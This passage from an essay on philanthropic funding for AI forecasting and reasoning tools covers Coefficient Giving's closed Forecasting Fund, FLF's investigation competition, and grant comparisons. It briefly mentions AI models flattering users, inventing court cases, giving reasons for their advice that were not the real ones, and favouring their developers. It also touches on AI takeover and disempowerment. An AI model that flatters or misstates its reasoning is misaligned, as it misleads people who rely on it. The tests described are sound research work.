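| Informativeness | Measure whether people know more after talking to the model |
| Calibration | Compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right |
| Honest explanation | Change the factor the model says decided its answer, and see whether the answer changes |
| Consistency | Ask the same question with different political framing |
| Fair treatment of debate | Ask the model to describe opposing views faithfully, and see how it responds to new evidence |

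The legislator voting on standby gas power stations could use the test for honest explanation. She could tell her tool to assume that the neighbouring country had no power to spare. If it still recommended imports, the neighbour's spare power probably wasn't the real reason for its advice.

Coefficient Giving expected AI companies to reduce obvious errors, such as invented court cases, because those errors lose customers. It thought the companies would concentrate on tasks that are easy to measure and economically important, and would leave subtler biases in place. It expected commercial pressure to work against reducing mild flattery, since users enjoy it. The call therefore relied on premise 6, that deliberate work can provide tools the market won't. Coefficient Giving wanted test results posted on public websites so that developers would compete to improve them.

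This reasoning also resembles Christiano's distinction between goals that are easy and hard to measure. But Coefficient Giving worried that lawmakers, executives and other powerful people would have to decide quickly about AI and might make catastrophic mistakes. It didn't argue that the public was slowly losing the ability to understand or correct institutions.

Applicants didn't need to share even this concern. Coefficient Giving expected only a minority of projects to focus directly on global catastrophic risks, and said that some of the best might come from people who doubted that such risks were likely or urgent. It expected general improvements in reasoning to carry over to the decisions it cared about most. This approach made the field larger, but the $8–10 million is a poor measure of support for the safety argument, because much of it may have gone to projects that weren't directly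 about catastrophic risk.

Coefficient Giving considered whether the grants might speed up dangerous AI. It judged that modest sums for specific uses were more likely to help than harm, and worded the call so that it would not reward work on deception or on AI that acts independently.

According to the call, leading models might forecast as well as superforecasters before 2030, even without special training. By July 2026, several AI systems had probably already done so on ForecastBench. That is a reason to shift funding from improving short-range accuracy to the other work in the call, such as making forecasts useful for particular decisions.

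### The end of the Forecasting Fund

The call closed to applications on schedule on 7 February 2026, the day after the deadline for this round. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced. The fund became inactive on 30 March.

Neither the February notice nor the fund's closing page gives a reason, so the closure isn't evidence that Coefficient Giving had lost faith in AI forecasting or in the safety argument. The post calling forecasting overrated appeared after the fund had closed, so its publication can't have caused the closure. But its author had been working on a draft for three years, and others had publicly made similar criticisms since at least 2024.

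The two announcements also do not state how much the original $8–10 million was cut or identify the winning projects. An unofficial figure puts the fund's total grants in 2025 at $15.9 million. If that is right, the original amount would have equalled between half and two-thirds of the 2025 total.

Coefficient Giving says it still makes the most important forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, its fund for AI risks. One commenter welcomed this because forecasting projects would presumably have to meet the same standards as other projects in the same fund. A critic of forecasting grants was also pleased, but expected Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million on them in 2026 or 2027.

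The change may affect some epistemic tools more than others. A fund for AI risks can more easily justify supporting a system that forecasts AI capabilities than a fact-checker for everyday political claims, unless the fact-checker's builder can show how it would help people deal with AI. If other funds do apply stricter standards, builders will have to state the safety argument more explicitly than the original call required.

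### A competition about viruses, black holes and eggs

In June 2026, a few months after the Forecasting Fund closed, FLF opened a competition with about $200,000 in prizes. FLF's *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* asked for ways to use AI to investigate difficult questions and leave a record that others could inspect and extend. Entries were due by 19 July. Prizes ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, and FLF estimated a 75% chance that it would offer a $50,000 winner further paid work.

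Each method had to work on three very different cases. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. Whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole is nearly settled, but the answer rests on physics that few people can follow. Whether eggs are healthy is an ordinary question, but it is vague unless it specifies how many eggs, for whom and compared with what.

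FLF divides an investigation into three layers. For the question about eggs, a system would first gather trials, surveys and dietary advice and extract their claims. It would then record which study supports which claim, who disputes it and why. Finally, it would judge how strong each conclusion is and suggest what to examine next. Keeping the layers separate lets someone accept the evidence but replace the judgement, so two people who disagree about eggs can still work from the same record.

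The COVID-19 case shows why FLF doesn't expect calculation alone to settle disputes. In 2024 two people debated the virus's origin for 15 hours for a stake of $100,000, and both judges decided that it had come from animals. Yet when six independent analyses applied probability theory to the same evidence, their odds ranged over 23 orders of magnitude. FLF hopes that a well-organised record would show readers which assumptions produced this gap.

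According to the *Judging Criteria*, entries should help a thoughtful person reason better than they could with existing research assistants. FLF also asked whether each method would improve as AI does. These requirements respond to the bitter lesson by discouraging elaborate software that duplicates what commercial products already do or soon will.

FLF intends to be one of the first users. It hopes the tools will inform its strategy, and thinks excellent work could influence how it spends millions of dollars a year. The hackathon had produced a similar tool for screening funding proposals. Stuhlmüller said he needed it, though the organisers weren't sure its scores were any good. Funders are convenient early users because they make many decisions and can report whether the advice helped. But they already care about careful reasoning, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that a parliament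 or a city council would adopt the tools.

### What the money was for

The table compares the main programmes and the reasons that funders gave at the time.

| Programme | Money | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants to Ought, 2018–2020 | About $3.1 million | Research relevant to AI alignment |
| Future Fund's grant to Ought, 2022 | $5 million | Supervising AI through its reasoning |
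| Contest on wisdom and philosophy, 2024 | $25,000 | Wiser choices in new situations |
| Manifund and Elicit's hackathon, 2025 | $10,000 | Fewer mistakes made in a rush |
| FLF's fellowship, 2025 | $25,000–50,000 per person | Avoiding gradual or sudden catastrophe |
| Cosmos and FIRE's second group | At most $240,000 | Open inquiry and independent thought |
| Coefficient Giving's call, closed February 2026 | $8–10 million planned, later reduced | Better high-stakes decisions |
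| FLF's competition, 2026 | About $200,000 | Trustworthy investigations that others can extend |

FLF's fellowship is the only entry in this table whose stated reason includes gradual catastrophe, and that reason also includes sudden catastrophe. The grants to Ought were for safety, but the concern was AI that people couldn't supervise. The contest, the hackathon and Coefficient Giving's call were mainly about better decisions. Public funders and companies have had other motives. For example, OpenAI's 2023 grants of $100,000 a team were for public input into AI.

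Some funders address gradual disempowerment without building epistemic tools. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, FLF's sister organisation, offered up to $4 million for projects to reduce AI-driven concentration of power and promote meaningful human agency. That money could pay for legal or economic research as easily as for software, so more funding for the problem doesn't necessarily mean more funding for these tools.

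### How the sums compare with AI safety funding

Excluding the fellowship, the four small programmes from 2024 to 2026 total less than $500,000. Coefficient Giving planned a call at least 16 times as large. Halving that call's budget would have cut the field's funding by roughly ten times the four programmes' combined total, so one funder's decision could matter more than several new contests.

But the call was small compared with other funding for AI safety. In early 2025 the same funder announced that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research through a single call for proposals, four to five times the $8–10 million planned for this one. Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners started a fund for alignment research in July 2025 with £15 million. Nobody publishes a complete total for AI safety spending, partly because AI companies don't report theirs in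 a comparable way.

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so even the unofficial figure of $15.9 million for forecasting would be less than 1.6% of that. In 2026 it offered $7 million for research on killing fish humanely, nearly as much as it had planned to spend on AI for forecasting and reasoning.

Related research can be funded under other names. In April 2026 the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) announced a $300,000 grant to study motivated reasoning, or reasoning biased towards a preferred conclusion, in language models. Coefficient Giving's call asked for this kind of research, but the award came from a programme for trustworthy AI. A count of grants with "epistemics" or "forecasting" in the title would miss it. The grant is larger than the most that Cosmos and FIRE could have spent on all 24 builders in their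 second group.

The field also started with very few people. If a thousand people work on existential risk, the 30% that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommended would be 300, compared with about 40 at the hackathon. The 30% covers more than epistemic tools, however, and the fellowship has since brought in more people.

### Who influenced whom

The best evidence that the argument influenced funders is that the same few people were involved in both the argument and the funding. Finnveden's 2024 essay was on the hackathon's reading list, and he attended the event. He also gave "substantial input" to Coefficient Giving's call, according to its acknowledgements. The call covers truthfulness tests, fact-tracing and work that AI companies might neglect, which match themes in his essays.

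Cotton-Barratt helped prepare the hackathon's list of project ideas with Goldhaber and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Coefficient Giving thanks Cotton-Barratt for his suggestions, and Forethought thanks Douglas and Goldhaber for their comments on the design sketches. Goldhaber worked at FLF, and he and Stuhlmüller contributed to its 2026 competition.

These connections make it very likely that researchers' ideas reached funders, but they don't show that the failure stories persuaded anyone to spend more. Finnveden's main argument is about avoidable mistakes, and Coefficient Giving used the same argument. Open Philanthropy had supported forecasting before his essays appeared. Better AI also made the tools cheaper to build, which might have attracted funders even without a new theory of catastrophe.

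The strongest evidence that the gradual argument had influence is FLF's fellowship announcement, which makes the argument in its own words. But the announcement doesn't show whether FLF would have run the same fellowship if it had worried only about a sudden takeover. Establishing that would require records of the alternatives FLF considered, or a statement from its staff about what changed their minds.

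Forethought, FLF and Coefficient Giving recommend similar tools, but they consulted many of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be. Cosmos and FIRE endorse the tools more independently, but for different reasons.

### Where the next money may come from

Coefficient Giving has closed the Forecasting Fund, but its president wrote in 2026 that it was increasing its AI and biosecurity work because transformative AI may arrive soon. Project Tailwind, one of its new programmes, looks for founders to take responsibility for AI safety problems that no organisation has taken on. A team building epistemic tools could argue that it is working on such a problem, though the programme's short description doesn't mention these tools.

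Employees of AI companies may soon give much more. *Closing the LTFF* explains why the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which has made AI safety grants since 2017, are replacing it with a new AI fund. It reports that funders are strongly interested in how to use billions of dollars from these employees. Even 1% of $1 billion would be $10 million, the top of Coefficient Giving's planned range.

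Such money would create a conflict of interest for some of the tools. A test of whether AI models are biased towards their own developers, for example, could embarrass the company whose shares made the donor rich. A donor who has left the company or sold those shares has less at stake, and a grantmaker can keep donors out of individual grant decisions. But people who already suspect that the tools are biased would want to know who paid for them, so builders who take this money would do well to publish their funding along with their methods.
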